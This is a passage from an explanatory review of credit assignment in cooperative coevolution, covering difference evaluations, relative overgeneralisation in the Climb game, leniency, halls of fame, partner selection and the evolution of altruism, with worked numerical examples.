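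A rover's individual score adds up Vⱼ/δ for every site, whatever the other rovers do. Its D counts only the sites where it is the closest rover, and subtracts what the second-closest would have scored there. If a site is worth 4 and the two closest rovers are 5 and 10 units away, their individual scores are 4/25 = 0.16 and 4/100 = 0.04. The closer rover's D is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, and the other's is 0. In this problem, D is easier to compute than G because a rover only needs to know which rovers are closest to the sites it can see.

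With 30 rovers, D gave the best results both when the program regularly returned the rovers to their starting point and when they kept exploring a changing area. The results are averages over 100 trials, or 30 trials for groups of 70 rovers. D's advantage grew with group size, as the noise calculation would suggest. Rovers scored by D also kept improving for longer than those scored by G and, unlike the individually scored rovers, did not decline.

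Rovers scored by D lost the most performance as sensor noise increased, but they remained far ahead even when the noise was 80% as large as the signal. Individually scored rovers did slightly better with more noise, which Agogino and Tumer attribute to the noise preventing them from learning some harmful behaviour.

Limited communication hurt rovers scored by D less than those scored by G. When rovers could detect one another only within 4 units, about 1% of the area, those scored by D did almost as well as with full information. Their performance fell at 2 units and also dipped at 10 units, where they had lost some alignment without gaining enough sensitivity to compensate. A further test limited which sites counted as well as which rovers. This helped the individually scored rovers, because a score based on nearby sites gave them less reason to compete for distant ones.

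According to the published abstract, evolution with aligned and sensitive scores outperformed evolution with G by up to 400%. The percentage in the manuscript compares improvements over rovers that behave randomly, so it does not mean that the rovers collected five times as much information. For example, if random rovers score 1,000, rovers scored by G reach 1,050 and rovers scored by D reach 1,250, the improvement over random behaviour is 50 with G and 250 with D. The improvement is 400% larger with D, but the group's score is only 19% higher.

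These numbers are invented, but the charts in the manuscript support this reading. In the tests of group size in a changing area, all the final scores lie between 1,050 and 1,350. *Evolving Multi Rover Systems in Dynamic and Noisy Environments*, an account of the same research by Tumer and Agogino, gives the gain as both "up to a factor of four" and 400%, though a factor of four is a gain of 300%. The published abstract also states that the advantage grows when the problem is larger, there is more noise or the members can communicate less. The manuscript supports this for size and communication, but noise hurt D the most in its tests, which makes the claim about noise less convincing.

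### Estimating a score that nobody observed

Calculating D requires a counterfactual score, which is what the group would have scored without one member. A simulation can often calculate this, but a team in the field observes only what happened. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) let each agent learn a private model that predicts G from its own situation and action. After each step, every agent receives the true value of G and updates its model. To approximate D, it then takes the true G and subtracts the model's prediction for a default situation and action.

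The researchers tested this on an extreme crowding problem in which 1,000 agents each choose one of ten nights to visit a bar. A night with x agents adds xe^(−x/10) to the group's score, and this contribution is highest at ten agents. The best arrangement puts ten agents on each of nine nights and the other 910 on the remaining night. Agents using the approximation learned more slowly than those using the true D but eventually did about as well, scoring almost ten times as high as agents trained on G.

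The table gives the results for rovers. "Correct direction" is the share of a million random situations in which the model correctly predicted whether an action would raise or lower G.

| Rovers | Score relative to true D | Gain over G | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 23% | 94% |
| 100 | 79% | 49% | 78% |

The larger group had a less accurate model but gained more from it, perhaps because G is a worse guide in larger groups. The researchers also put controllers trained in simulation on five real robots, with people standing in for the sites. The robots observed nine of the ten people in one trial and all ten after the people had moved, although they relied on a central computer for the other robots' positions.

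It is not fully clear why the approximation works so well. The model has no information about what the other agents did in the current test, so subtracting its prediction cannot cancel their effects on G as the true D does. Subtracting the same prediction for every candidate in a population would not change their ranking, but in the evolutionary version each network has its own model, so the predictions can differ. Colby and colleagues point out that the models become more accurate as the other agents settle into stable behaviour, but by then there is also less noise to remove.

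An aligned score only has to rank an agent's possible behaviours in the same order as G does, and doesn't have to estimate D accurately. Cook and Tumer (2024) explore learning such scores locally in *Learning Aligned Local Evaluations For Better Credit Assignment In Cooperative Coevolution*.

### When several agents have to change together

Suppose a site is worth 4 points, but only if at least three rovers visit it at the same time. With one or two rovers there, removing one doesn't change G, so D is 0 for each. With exactly three, D is 4 for each. With four or more, D is 0 again because the group can spare any one rover. A rover that reaches the site and waits for help scores no more than one that leaves. This is consistent with the proof of alignment, since no single rover can improve G in this situation either.

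*A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) presents a theorem that offers a possible solution to this problem. It models two agents as very large populations in which the share of each action grows or shrinks according to its average payoff. If the best action currently has a below-average payoff because the partner rarely chooses the matching action, an agent is more likely to choose the best action in the next generation under the difference evaluation D than under the group's score G.

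The derivation shows that the benefit is limited. In this model, D adds the same positive amount to the payoff of every action. Suppose 10% of the population chooses the best action, which has a payoff of 2 when the average is 4. Under G, its share falls to 10% × 2/4 = 5%. If D adds 6 to every payoff, the share still falls, but only to 10% × 8/10 = 8%. Adding 6 to G would have the same effect, so the benefit comes from weaker selection, not from better information about who contributed.

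Rockefeller and colleagues instead used "fitness critics" to reward behaviour that would help if the right partners were present. A critic is a neural network that estimates how valuable an action is in a given situation. It learns from many earlier tests with different teammates, so a rover can receive credit for reaching a site even if the others failed to arrive. The rover's fitness is either the average or the highest of the critic's estimates during the test.

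In the main experiments, 15 rovers had 50 time steps to visit four sites worth 1 to 4 points, and each rover had its own population of 50 networks. The researchers varied the number of rovers that had to be at a site together. They compared critics trained on D with D from a single test and with the average D from ten tests:

- With three rovers per site, all the methods learned the task.
- With four, D from a single test gave poor results, and the average of ten tests did better.
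- With five, D from a single test was ineffective, while the average still helped.
- With six, only teams with critics learned effectively.

Critics that used the highest estimate did better than those that used the average. Rockefeller and colleagues suspect that this optimism encourages rovers to explore rare but valuable behaviour. But unlike D, a critic's estimate is not guaranteed to be aligned, so a rover might score well for reaching a site where help never comes.

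Fontbonne, Maudet and Bredeche (2023), in *Adaptive Team Cooperative Co-Evolution for a Multi-Rover Distribution Problem*, describe D++, another extension of D, which adds imaginary helpers to the calculation. If a site needs three rovers and one is waiting there, the program can credit it with what it would achieve if two more were there. This gives the waiting rover a reason to stay, but the designer has to know in advance how many helpers the task needs.

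### Changing a few members at a time

The researchers behind the 2022 resource-allocation study estimate contributions without removing anyone. Their program changes one member's genome, tests the team again and keeps the change if the score is no lower. If the members contribute separately to the total and the others stay the same, the change in G equals the change in that member's contribution:

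G(new) − G(old) = gᵢ(new) − gᵢ(old)

This is D with the member's previous genome as the default, so it needs no artificial default. Changing one member at a time makes the credit clear, but it can be slow and can leave the team stuck. Fontbonne and colleagues give an example in which 60 robots choose among seven resources, each far more valuable when exactly ten robots choose it. With 10, 10, 10, 10, 7, 7 and 6 robots at the resources, the score is about 113.3, and no move by a single robot improves it. Moving three robots from the group of six to one of the groups of seven would fill a fifth resource and raise the score to about 134.5. The best arrangement, with six full resources and one empty, scores 154.5.

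The program can therefore change k members at once. A larger k lets it find changes that work only in combination, but again makes the members' individual contributions harder to separate. In the 2023 experiments, four simulated rovers started in the middle of a circle of ten sites. Each rover had a neural network with 658 parameters, and the researchers ran each method 16 times.

In one version of the task, every site gave 1 point if at least one rover reached it, so the rovers only had to spread out. All the runs that changed one or two members at a time reached the maximum of 4 points, and changing one was about twice as fast as changing two. Only one of the 16 runs that changed all four members reached the maximum, and only one of the runs with teams of clones did.

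In the other version, two of the ten sites each gave 3 points if two rovers reached the site together, and nothing otherwise. The maximum was 6 points, with two rovers at each of these sites. Two runs with k = 1 and two with k = 2 reached this score, but no team of clones and no run that changed all four members did.

Surprisingly, runs with k = 1 could succeed even though the task seemed to require two rovers to change together. The rovers could sense one another, so a mutation in one rover's network could also alter another's path. In one successful run, a change to a single rover led a teammate to join it at a site that needed two. Keeping changes that left the score the same also helped. When Fontbonne and colleagues kept only changes that improved the score, most runs with k = 1 got stuck at 4 points, while runs with k = 2 mainly progressed more slowly.

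A designer usually cannot tell in advance how many members to change, so Fontbonne and colleagues let the program choose this number, k, in each generation. The program favoured values that had led to improvements but still tried others. In both tasks it performed nearly as well as with the best fixed k, but it was slightly slower because some of its tests used worse values.

### Several teams or several goals

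An agent may have to work in more than one team. In 2022 experiments, Cook and Tumer trained agents to cooperate in many combinations, such as all 35 possible teams of four from seven agents. An agent's score is the sum of its D in each of its teams, and this sum is aligned with the total score of all the teams. Cook and Tumer report significantly better results than with fitness based on one team at a time.

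They also argue that improving one team's score need not lower another's. This may not hold when an agent uses the same controller in every team, because a change that helps one team can hurt another, and alignment guarantees only that the total improves.

A group can also have several goals that are not combined into a single score, such as covering a wide area and using little energy. In *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer take the teams with the best trade-offs and measure the region of possible results that at least one of these teams matches or beats. A member's contribution is the amount by which this region shrinks when a default replaces that member. Suppose one team scores 3 on the first goal and 1 on the second, and another scores 1 and 3. Each team's region has an area of 3, and the two overlap by 1, so the combined area is 5. If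 replacing one member of the first team lowers its scores to 1 and 1, the combined area falls to 3, and the member's contribution is 2.

The program evolves whole teams but uses these contributions to choose which members go into new teams. A useful member of a mediocre team can therefore survive, which addresses the main problem with selecting whole teams of different genomes. In the researchers' rover experiments, this method found better trade-offs than a standard algorithm, and found good ones faster.

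### Do marginal scores produce better teams?

Two studies from 2026 evolved teams of spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. *Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (Rodriquez and Ghawaly, 2026) scored each network by its marginal contribution, which is D calculated by removing the network, averaged over every possible group containing that network. With groups of three drawn from a population of 100, each network belongs to 4,851 groups.

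The evolved groups did significantly better than single networks on classification, prediction and control tasks. They also beat the best groups the researchers could assemble from networks evolved alone. This is good evidence for evolving networks as members of a group. But these comparisons did not include groups whose members all received the group's score, so it is unclear from them whether the benefit came from the marginal score or simply from evolving the networks together.

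*Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (Rodriquez and Ghawaly, 2026) later made that comparison on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), and building enough momentum to drive up a hill (MountainCar). Each team had three networks, one from each of three populations, and acted either on their combined output or on the choice of the most confident network. The table gives the median result of 50 runs, and higher numbers are better.

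| Task | How the team acts | Every member gets G | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Combined output | 498.0 | 496.9 |
| CartPole | Most confident | 497.5 | 495.0 |
| Acrobot | Combined output | −89.8 | −106.5 |
| Acrobot | Most confident | −88.6 | −93.0 |
| MountainCar | Combined output | −106.1 | −107.9 |
| MountainCar | Most confident | −109.8 | −109.8 |

Marginal scores generally made members behave more differently, except in MountainCar with combined output, but they did not make the teams better. The differences in team performance were small in most cases, though the Acrobot teams with combined output did noticeably worse. Rodriquez and Ghawaly point out that members can differ in ways that do not matter for the task.

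Team size may be part of the reason. In the simple noise calculation, the correlation between one member's contribution and the score of a team of three is 0.58, so there is much less noise to remove than with 30 or 100 members. The CartPole teams were also close to the maximum score of 500, which left little room for improvement.

The marginal score may also have favoured the wrong networks, because the program tested each candidate with only one pair of partners per generation. Suppose one pair scores 490 on CartPole without its candidate and 500 with it, while another pair scores 100 without its candidate and 400 with it. The marginal contributions are 10 and 300, so selection favours the second candidate, although its team scores lower. The proof that D is aligned compares two behaviours of one agent with the same teammates, so it does not cover candidates with different teammates. The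 study did not test whether this explains the results.

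## Which partners should an agent be scored with?

An aligned score shows whether a change in one agent helps the group while its teammates stay the same. In cooperative coevolution, however, the program also has to choose the teammates, and an agent that would be perfect with the right partner can score badly with the partners it gets. The search can therefore settle on a mediocre team even when all the agents share one goal and receive the group's score.

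### The Climb game

In a small game called Climb, two agents each choose action A, B or C, and both receive the same payoff. Each row of the table shows the payoffs for one of the first agent's actions against each of its partner's actions, followed by the row's average and highest payoff. The penalty of −30 can be changed, and a larger penalty makes the game harder.

| First agent | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average | Highest |
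|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 | 11 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 |

The best team scores 11 points, with both agents playing A. But if the program tests the first agent with partners that play A, B and C equally often, and averages the results, C scores highest because it never incurs the penalty, although it can score at most 5. A has the worst average. If the program instead scores each action with its best partner, A scores highest.

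Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, calls this problem relative overgeneralisation, the tendency of cooperative coevolution to favour agents that do passably with many partners over those that do best with the right one. The tendency is strong in Climb. A has the best average only when more than 61% of partners already play it, assuming the other partners divide evenly between B and C.

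The difference evaluation D does not solve this problem. With C as the default action, D subtracts 1.67 from each average, which gives −8, −7.33 and 0 for A, B and C. The order stays the same because D removes the partners' effect from the score without changing who the partners are.

### Where the populations come to rest

Wiegand models the process with two infinitely large populations. Let xᵢ be the share of the first population that plays action i, yⱼ the share of the second that plays action j, and aᵢⱼ the payoff when they meet. An action's fitness is its average payoff against the whole of the other population:

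uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ  and  wⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ

Each action's share then grows or shrinks in proportion to its fitness relative to its population's average:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ uᵢ / Σₖ xₖ uₖ  and  yⱼ′ = yⱼ wⱼ / Σₖ yₖ wₖ

An action that does 20% better than average therefore increases its share by 20% in one generation. Negative payoffs would produce meaningless shares, so the same constant is usually added to every payoff to raise the lowest to 1. In Climb this constant is 31.

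Suppose all the actions start with equal shares. The first population's fitness values are 24.67 for A, 25.33 for B and 32.67 for C, so after one generation the shares are 29.8%, 30.6% and 39.5%. In the second population, C rises to 41.9%. As C spreads there, B becomes the best choice for the first agent, since B scores 6 against C while C scores only 5. Once B has spread in the first population, it becomes the best choice for the second agent too, and both populations end up playing B for 7 points. (In a finite population B might die out on the way, and mutation would have to bring it back.)

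Once both populations play B, neither can reach A. An agent that switches to A while its partner still plays B scores −30 instead of 7, so selection removes it. Both agents would have to switch at the same time, but each population evolves separately.

Wiegand proves that a pair is stable if its payoff is the highest in both its row and its column. Populations that come close enough to such a pair move towards it and stay there. In Climb, A with A and B with B meet this condition, but C with C does not, because B does better against C. If one pair has a higher payoff than any other, it is stable, so populations that find the best team will keep it, though whether they find it depends on where they start.

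Every agent in this model meets every possible partner, so there is no sampling error, and there is no shortage of candidates. The failure comes from averaging over partners. Wiegand points out that a simple genetic algorithm working on complete solutions does not get stuck like this under the same assumptions.

A pair's payoff is also a poor guide to how many starting points lead to it. In another test, Wiegand used a grid of 64 payoffs with one peak of 100 and another of 75, and followed the equations from thousands of random starting points. The heights of the peaks stayed fixed while the payoffs around them changed, so that the higher peak covered 44% of the grid when it was broad and less than 5% in the narrowest version. The populations always ended on one of the two peaks, but more of them ended on the lower one as the higher one became narrower.

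Running the program longer does not necessarily help. Wiegand considers a string of bits whose score rises with each additional zero, except that the string of all ones scores highest. Suppose the program divides the string into four or more parts and evolves each separately, keeping one candidate for each part. If at least two parts contain a zero, changing one of them to all ones lowers the score, because it removes zeros while another part still contains one. The program rejects the change however long it runs. An ordinary algorithm that can mutate the whole string at once will eventually find the all-ones string, but this may take impractically long.

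Favouring agents that do passably with many partners can be useful. An agent in Climb that plays C never scores below zero, which could be valuable if its partner might break down or be replaced. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, note that relative overgeneralisation may shift a search from the best result towards a robust one, and that which matters more depends on the problem. For a team that will always work together, such as the parts of one machine, robustness to other partners has little value.

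### Crediting an agent with its best partner

One remedy is to give an agent some credit for what it could achieve with an ideal partner. Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003), in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, biased the search in this way, using a weighted sum:

fitness = (1 − δ) × score with the partners tested + δ × estimated score with the ideal partner

At δ = 0 this is ordinary cooperative coevolution. At δ = 1 the current partners have no effect, and each population evolves independently towards whatever has the highest estimate.

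The researchers tested the bias on three kinds of problem and concluded that it can help coevolution find better results in some of them.

The weight δ is hard to choose in advance without knowing how large the penalty for mismatched agents can be. In Climb with evenly mixed partners and a perfect estimate, a weight of 0.5 gives A a fitness of 2.33 and C a higher fitness of 3.33. At 0.6, A scores higher, with 4.07 to C's 3.67. A overtakes C at a weight of about 0.57 when the penalty is −30, but at 0.94 when the penalty is −300.

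Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004) studied this difficulty in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, using problems with a broad low peak and a narrow high one. They gave the program the true ideal partner for every candidate, so any remaining difficulty came from the weighting. The results still depended heavily on the height, breadth and position of the peaks, though a version that applied the bias at random was less sensitive to them.

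In a real problem, the program doesn't know the ideal partner and has to estimate it. *Sustainable Cooperative Coevolution with a Multi-Armed Bandit* (2013) raises this as an objection to the whole approach. Researchers had suggested using the most successful partners found so far, or those that worked well with similar agents, but according to the paper, nobody seemed to have compared these substitutes with known ideal partners. Giving a poor estimate a high weight can make the search worse than using no bias.

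Agents can fail to coordinate even when the ideal partner is known perfectly. Suppose two agents each score 10 if they play the same action, A or B, and −30 if they play different actions. Each action scores 10 with its ideal partner, so full bias gives the agents no reason to settle on the same one. Scoring with actual partners does, because A scores higher than B once most partners play A. Some weight on actual partners is therefore useful when there are several equally good solutions.

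### Leniency towards bad partners

Leniency does not require estimating the ideal partner. The program tests an agent with several partners and keeps only the highest score, ignoring failures that the partners may have caused. The next table shows the expected highest score for each action in Climb when the program draws partners at random and all three actions are equally common.

| Partners tested | A | B | C |
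|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 6.72 | 4.34 |
| 10 | 10.81 | 6.98 | 4.91 |

A and C tie with two partners, and A is clearly ahead with three. Averaging over ten partners would not have this effect, because it would only measure the misleading averages more precisely.

The program needs more partners if the right one is rare. Suppose only 10% of partners play A, while B and C have 45% each. With five partners, A's expected highest score is about 4 and B's is about 7. A overtakes B only when the program tests ten partners. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes a proof by Liviu Panait, Karl Tuyls and Sean Luke that, in the model with infinite populations, a sufficiently large number of partners makes the probability of reaching the best solution as close to 1 as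 the user wants. The paper extends the result from two populations to any number. But the number of partners needed may be too large to test in practice.

Each extra partner requires another test, which leaves fewer generations for the same amount of computing. Panait, Sullivan and Luke argue that a program should be lenient mainly at the start, when partners are still trying many different actions. Later, most partners behave alike, so testing more of them provides little new information.

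They tried this on a problem with two peaks, in which each agent chose one of 1,024 positions on a scale from 0 to 64. The lower peak scored 950 and the higher one 1,050. Moving one agent 8 units away from the lower peak reduced the score by about 8 points, but the same move from the higher peak reduced it by 150. The program could run up to 17,600 tests. It always included the best partner from the previous generation and picked any others in small contests that favoured fitter ones. The table shows the average final result over 250 runs, with the approximate number of generations possible within the test limit.

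| Partners per test | Generations | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 960 |
| 2 | 275 | 989 |
| 5 | 110 | 1,031 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,042 |
| 10 for five generations, then 2 | 255 | 1,047 |

If every run ended exactly on a peak, these averages would mean that about 10% of runs found the higher peak with one partner, 92% with ten and 97% with the decreasing scheme. The decreasing scheme was significantly better than any fixed number from one to ten. It also did best on a problem with a single curved ridge, but the choice of scheme hardly mattered there because they all came within 0.2 points of the maximum of 1,000.

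Panait and colleagues did not tune the decreasing scheme, and they acknowledge that testing the whole population with the same partners in each generation limited how many combinations the program explored. Their result supports early leniency on a problem with a narrow best peak, but their numbers of partners are unlikely to suit every problem. In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008) used mathematical models to study cooperative coevolution and a form of reinforcement learning, and found that in two coordination games the degree of leniency affected the outcome far more than the choice of method.

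Leniency can also lead the program to overrate an agent. Suppose one agent reliably scores 6, while another scores 10 in one test out of ten and 0 in the rest, regardless of its partner. The unreliable agent averages only 1, but its expected highest score over ten tests is 6.5, so leniency favours it. The highest score alone doesn't show whether an agent's failures came from bad partners or from the agent itself.

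A good team can have the same misleading effect. Rollins and Schrum tested each of their simulated predators in ten random teams, partly because a bad agent is unlikely to land in a good team repeatedly. This protection works if the program averages the results, but if it keeps only the highest, a bad agent needs just one good team to get a high score. Suppose an agent contributes nothing, but one of its ten teams scores 20 without its help. Another agent adds 3 points to every team it joins, but its best team would have scored only 15 without it. Leniency gives them 20 and 18, so the useless agent ranks higher. With D in place of the team's score, they would receive 0 and 3.

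### Halls of fame and difference evaluations

Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, combined D with leniency and with a hall of fame. In competitive coevolution, a hall of fame keeps strong individuals from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. Colby and Tumer stored whole teams instead. After each generation, they added the best new team if it beat every stored team. They then used the best team in the hall as an estimate of the ideal partners.

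An agent's fitness was a weighted sum of its contributions to two teams:

Fᵢ = αDᵢ + (1 − α)(G_HOF+i − G_HOF)

Dᵢ is the agent's difference evaluation in its current team, G_HOF is the score of the best stored team, and G_HOF+i is that team's score when agent i replaces the corresponding member. The experiments used α = 0.5. If the best stored team scores 40 and would score 43 with agent i, and Dᵢ is 1, the agent's fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

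Colby and Tumer tested this method against three others, which used G alone, D alone, and D with leniency. The lenient version kept each agent's highest D from ten teams at first, then dropped one team every 200 generations until one remained. Each agent was a neural network with its own population, and teams had from 10 to 100 agents. In one task, the agents had to spread out from the centre of a square, and the group's score was the average distance from each agent to its nearest teammate. The other was the rover task, with as many sites as rovers.

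The ranking was similar in both tasks:

- D beat G at every team size.
- Adding leniency to D made almost no difference to teams of ten in the spreading task and helped slightly in the rover task. In both tasks it helped more as teams grew.
- D with the hall of fame did best throughout, and its lead over G also increased with team size.

Colby and Tumer report that D improved performance over G by up to 50%, and D with the hall of fame by up to 75%. They ran each method 100 times on the spreading task and 50 times on the rover task, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. They suggest that leniency added little to D in small teams because both make an agent's score less dependent on its teammates. Neither removes that dependence completely in a team of 100.

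Extra computing may explain part of the improvement. Colby and Tumer plot performance against generations, but the lenient program tested more teams in each generation. Over 3,000 generations, its schedule totals four times as many team tests as D alone. The hall of fame also needs more computing, because finding G_HOF+i seems to require another simulation for every agent in every team. A comparison with equal computing could have been closer, especially for large teams. Colby and Tumer also didn't test leniency or the hall of fame with G, so the experiments don't show how well either works without D.

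The formula for D in the spreading task also contains a mistake. With δᵢ as the distance from agent i to its nearest teammate, N as the number of agents and δ_def as a fixed default distance, the paper prints:

Dⱼ = (Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢ + δ_def) / N

This is only the term that D should subtract. The full difference evaluation is:

Dⱼ = G − (Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢ + δ_def) / N

To keep D aligned, the program must also measure the other agents' distances as if agent j were absent. The printed term would then be the same whatever agent j did, so it could not guide evolution on its own. Since evolution on D worked well, the program probably used the full version, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

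A hall of fame helps only if the teams stored in it are good. Suppose the best stored team in Climb plays B and B, for 7 points. An agent that plays A in this team lowers the score to −30, so its contribution is −37. This causes further selection against A, even though the best solution requires both agents to play A. If the stored team played A and A, it would guide both populations to that solution. Storing the best team therefore works well if good teams sometimes appear by chance, or if a team can improve one member at a time. Teams can improve this way at spreading out and observing sites, so Colby and Tumer's tasks were less demanding than Climb in this respect.

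### Choosing partners on a limited budget

Testing every agent with every partner quickly becomes impractical. Two populations of ten have 100 pairs, and three have 1,000 combinations. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) restricted their populations to ten when they tested every attacker against every defender in a simulated computer network.

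Most programs test each agent with only a few partners. In Potter and De Jong's original scheme, each agent works with the current best member of every other population. *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines* (2014) notes that Potter and De Jong also suggested a version for parts that depend strongly on one another. It also tests the agent with a random partner and keeps the higher of the two scores. An agent can then score well by improving the current solution or by doing well with the random partner, which may lead the search to a different solution.

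Evidence is mixed on whether the best partner alone is enough to score an agent. In *Partnering Strategies for Fitness Evaluation in a Pyramidal Evolutionary Algorithm* (2008), always choosing the best partner was the one simple rule that did worse than the others on two problems, and using two random partners produced the best solutions overall. The paper attributes this to better sampling and greater diversity. In *On Design Mining* (2015), however, at every level of interaction tested, programs that used only the best partners improved faster early in the search than those that spent some evaluations on additional partners.

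That early result is consistent with the advice to be most lenient at the start, because early progress and the final result are different measures. A program that follows the current best partner can climb a broad peak quickly and then get stuck there. In the experiment with peaks of 950 and 1,050, scoring with one partner allowed ten times as many generations as scoring with ten, but still produced the worst final result. If the problem has only one peak, or the user needs a decent answer quickly, the extra partners may not be worth the extra computation.

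*Designing Morphologies of Soft Medical Devices Using Cooperative Neuro Coevolution* (Alcaraz-Herrera, Adamatzky and colleagues, 2025) compared more partner-choice rules than most experiments do. The task was to design a soft, bending device intended to deliver drugs to hard-to-reach parts of the body. One population contained body shapes built from small blocks of active and passive material, and the other contained controllers that set when each active block would contract. A simulation scored each pair by how far the device bent upwards.

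Both populations had 25 members. The program tested each member with the n fittest members of the other population, the n worst, a mixture of the two, or n chosen at random. The researchers tried n = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with ten runs of 200 generations for each setting. Only the rule that used the fittest partners made useful progress and passed the researchers' threshold for bending. With random partners, the devices did not tend to improve. With the worst partners or the mixture, they made some early progress and then stalled.

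Under the successful rule, scoring an agent with two partners gave the best results, followed by three and five, which did not differ significantly. One partner did worse, and ten did worst, even though testing ten partners took far more simulations because every run had the same number of generations.

The program's use of the average score may explain much of this. A body that bends well needs a controller with the right timing, and an average over random controllers includes many with the wrong timing. Even the fittest ten of 25 partners include some mediocre controllers, and this is the condition in which A loses to C in Climb. Alcaraz-Herrera and colleagues did not test the highest score, so their experiment is good evidence against averaging over random partners, but not against random partners in general. The earlier success with two random partners shows that choosing partners at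 random can work elsewhere.

Averaging over several partners may also have made the best body more robust to changes in timing. The researchers expected interference to distort the control signals in a real device, so they tested this body with 1,000 random timing patterns. On average, it bent further than the best body from an earlier method that evolved a single population. They did not test whether averaging caused this robustness, but relative overgeneralisation would tend to produce it, and in this case the user wanted a robust body.

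A good rule for choosing partners does not guarantee that cooperative coevolution will beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. In *Cooperative Coevolution versus Monolithic Evolutionary Search for Semi-Supervised Tabular Classification*, Toutouh (2026) compared the two on classifying rows of data when only 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples had labels. One part of the solution selected the columns that two models would use, and the other determined when to treat the models' guesses as real labels. The cooperative algorithm evolved the parts separately and gave each candidate its highest score from tests with the best partner and several random ones. The ordinary algorithm put both parts in one genome.

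Most comparisons between the two programs on new data ended in a statistical draw. The ordinary program reached higher fitness during the search, and its population remained more diverse. It also had no partners to choose, because each genome already contained both parts. With only two parts, the genome is short enough that dividing the search may save little. The cooperative program's cost per generation was proportional to:

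(N_A + N_B) × (R + 1) × K

N_A and N_B are the sizes of the two populations, R is the number of random partners, and K is how many times the program repeats each test with different labelled examples. With 20 candidates in each population, the best partner plus two random ones, and three repeats, each generation takes 40 × 3 × 3 = 360 runs. Using only the best partner would take 120.

Some programs reduce the number of tests they need by keeping records of earlier ones. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) describes a search for situations in which an autonomous system becomes dangerous. Each test requires a slow simulation. One population contains scenarios and the other contains outputs from the system's machine-learning component. The program tests each candidate with at least a set number of partners, gives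 priority to partners in an archive, and never simulates the same pair twice. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* also recommends archives, and notes that testing a candidate with a very small set of well-chosen partners can sometimes be as informative as testing it with the whole population.

Choosing partners is simpler when the program builds a team one member at a time. *Large Language Model-Driven Cooperative Operator Ensemble Evolution for Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a method for deciding the order in which jobs pass through a series of machines. A language model writes rules for removing jobs from a schedule so that the program can rearrange them. The program tells the language model which rules it has already chosen, and scores each new rule by how useful it is when added to them. These are the partners the new rule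 will have, so the score is appropriate for the next choice. But the program can still reject a rule that would be excellent with a different set, and it would have to replace several earlier choices to find out.

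## What happens when helping the group costs the helper?

An agent that helps its group can lose out even when every score is accurate. Better credit assignment solves a different problem, in which a helper scores badly because the program fails to measure its contribution. In *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated teams of 20 artificial ants. A small food item earned 1 point for the ant that carried it to the nest. A large one was worth 16 points but took two ants to move, and the program divided its points equally among all 20, so each ant got 0.8 whether or not it had helped. Two ants that moved a large item earned the team 14 points more than if each had fetched a small one, but each of them ended up 0.2 points worse off.

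Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an individual's reproductive success and raises that of others. A designer who is free to choose the score can remove this conflict between individual and group, for example by using the difference evaluation D. If either ant had been missing, the large item would have stayed where it was, so each of the two has a D of 16, while an ant that fetches a small item has a D of 1. The conflict remains when selection has to act on what the agents themselves gain. Animals, for example, pass on their genes only if they survive and breed, and a robot in embodied evolution may be able to measure only its own success.

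### Two groups of ten

Suppose an agent leaves 1 + 5q offspring, where q is the share of helpers in its group. Helpers leave one fewer because helping takes effort. Offspring behave like their parents. There are two groups of ten agents, one with 8 helpers and one with 2.

| Group | Helpers | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Total offspring | Helpers among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
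| First | 8 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 42 | 32 (76%) |
| Second | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 60 | 34 (57%) |

The share of helpers falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% in the first and from 20% to 11% in the second. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%, because the group with more helpers leaves more than twice as many offspring.

No helper gains by helping. If one helper in the first group stopped, it would leave 4.5 offspring instead of 4, while the group's total would fall from 42 to 38. The overall rise in the share of helpers depends on how they are distributed between the groups. With 5 helpers in each group, every helper leaves 2.5 offspring and every non-helper 3.5, so the share of helpers falls from 50% to 42%.

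In a single well-mixed population, this decline continues until no helpers are left. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that selection lowers the population's average fitness in every generation as this happens. In this example, a group of only helpers would leave 5 offspring per member, while a group with no helpers leaves 1.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects in this example. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

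Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

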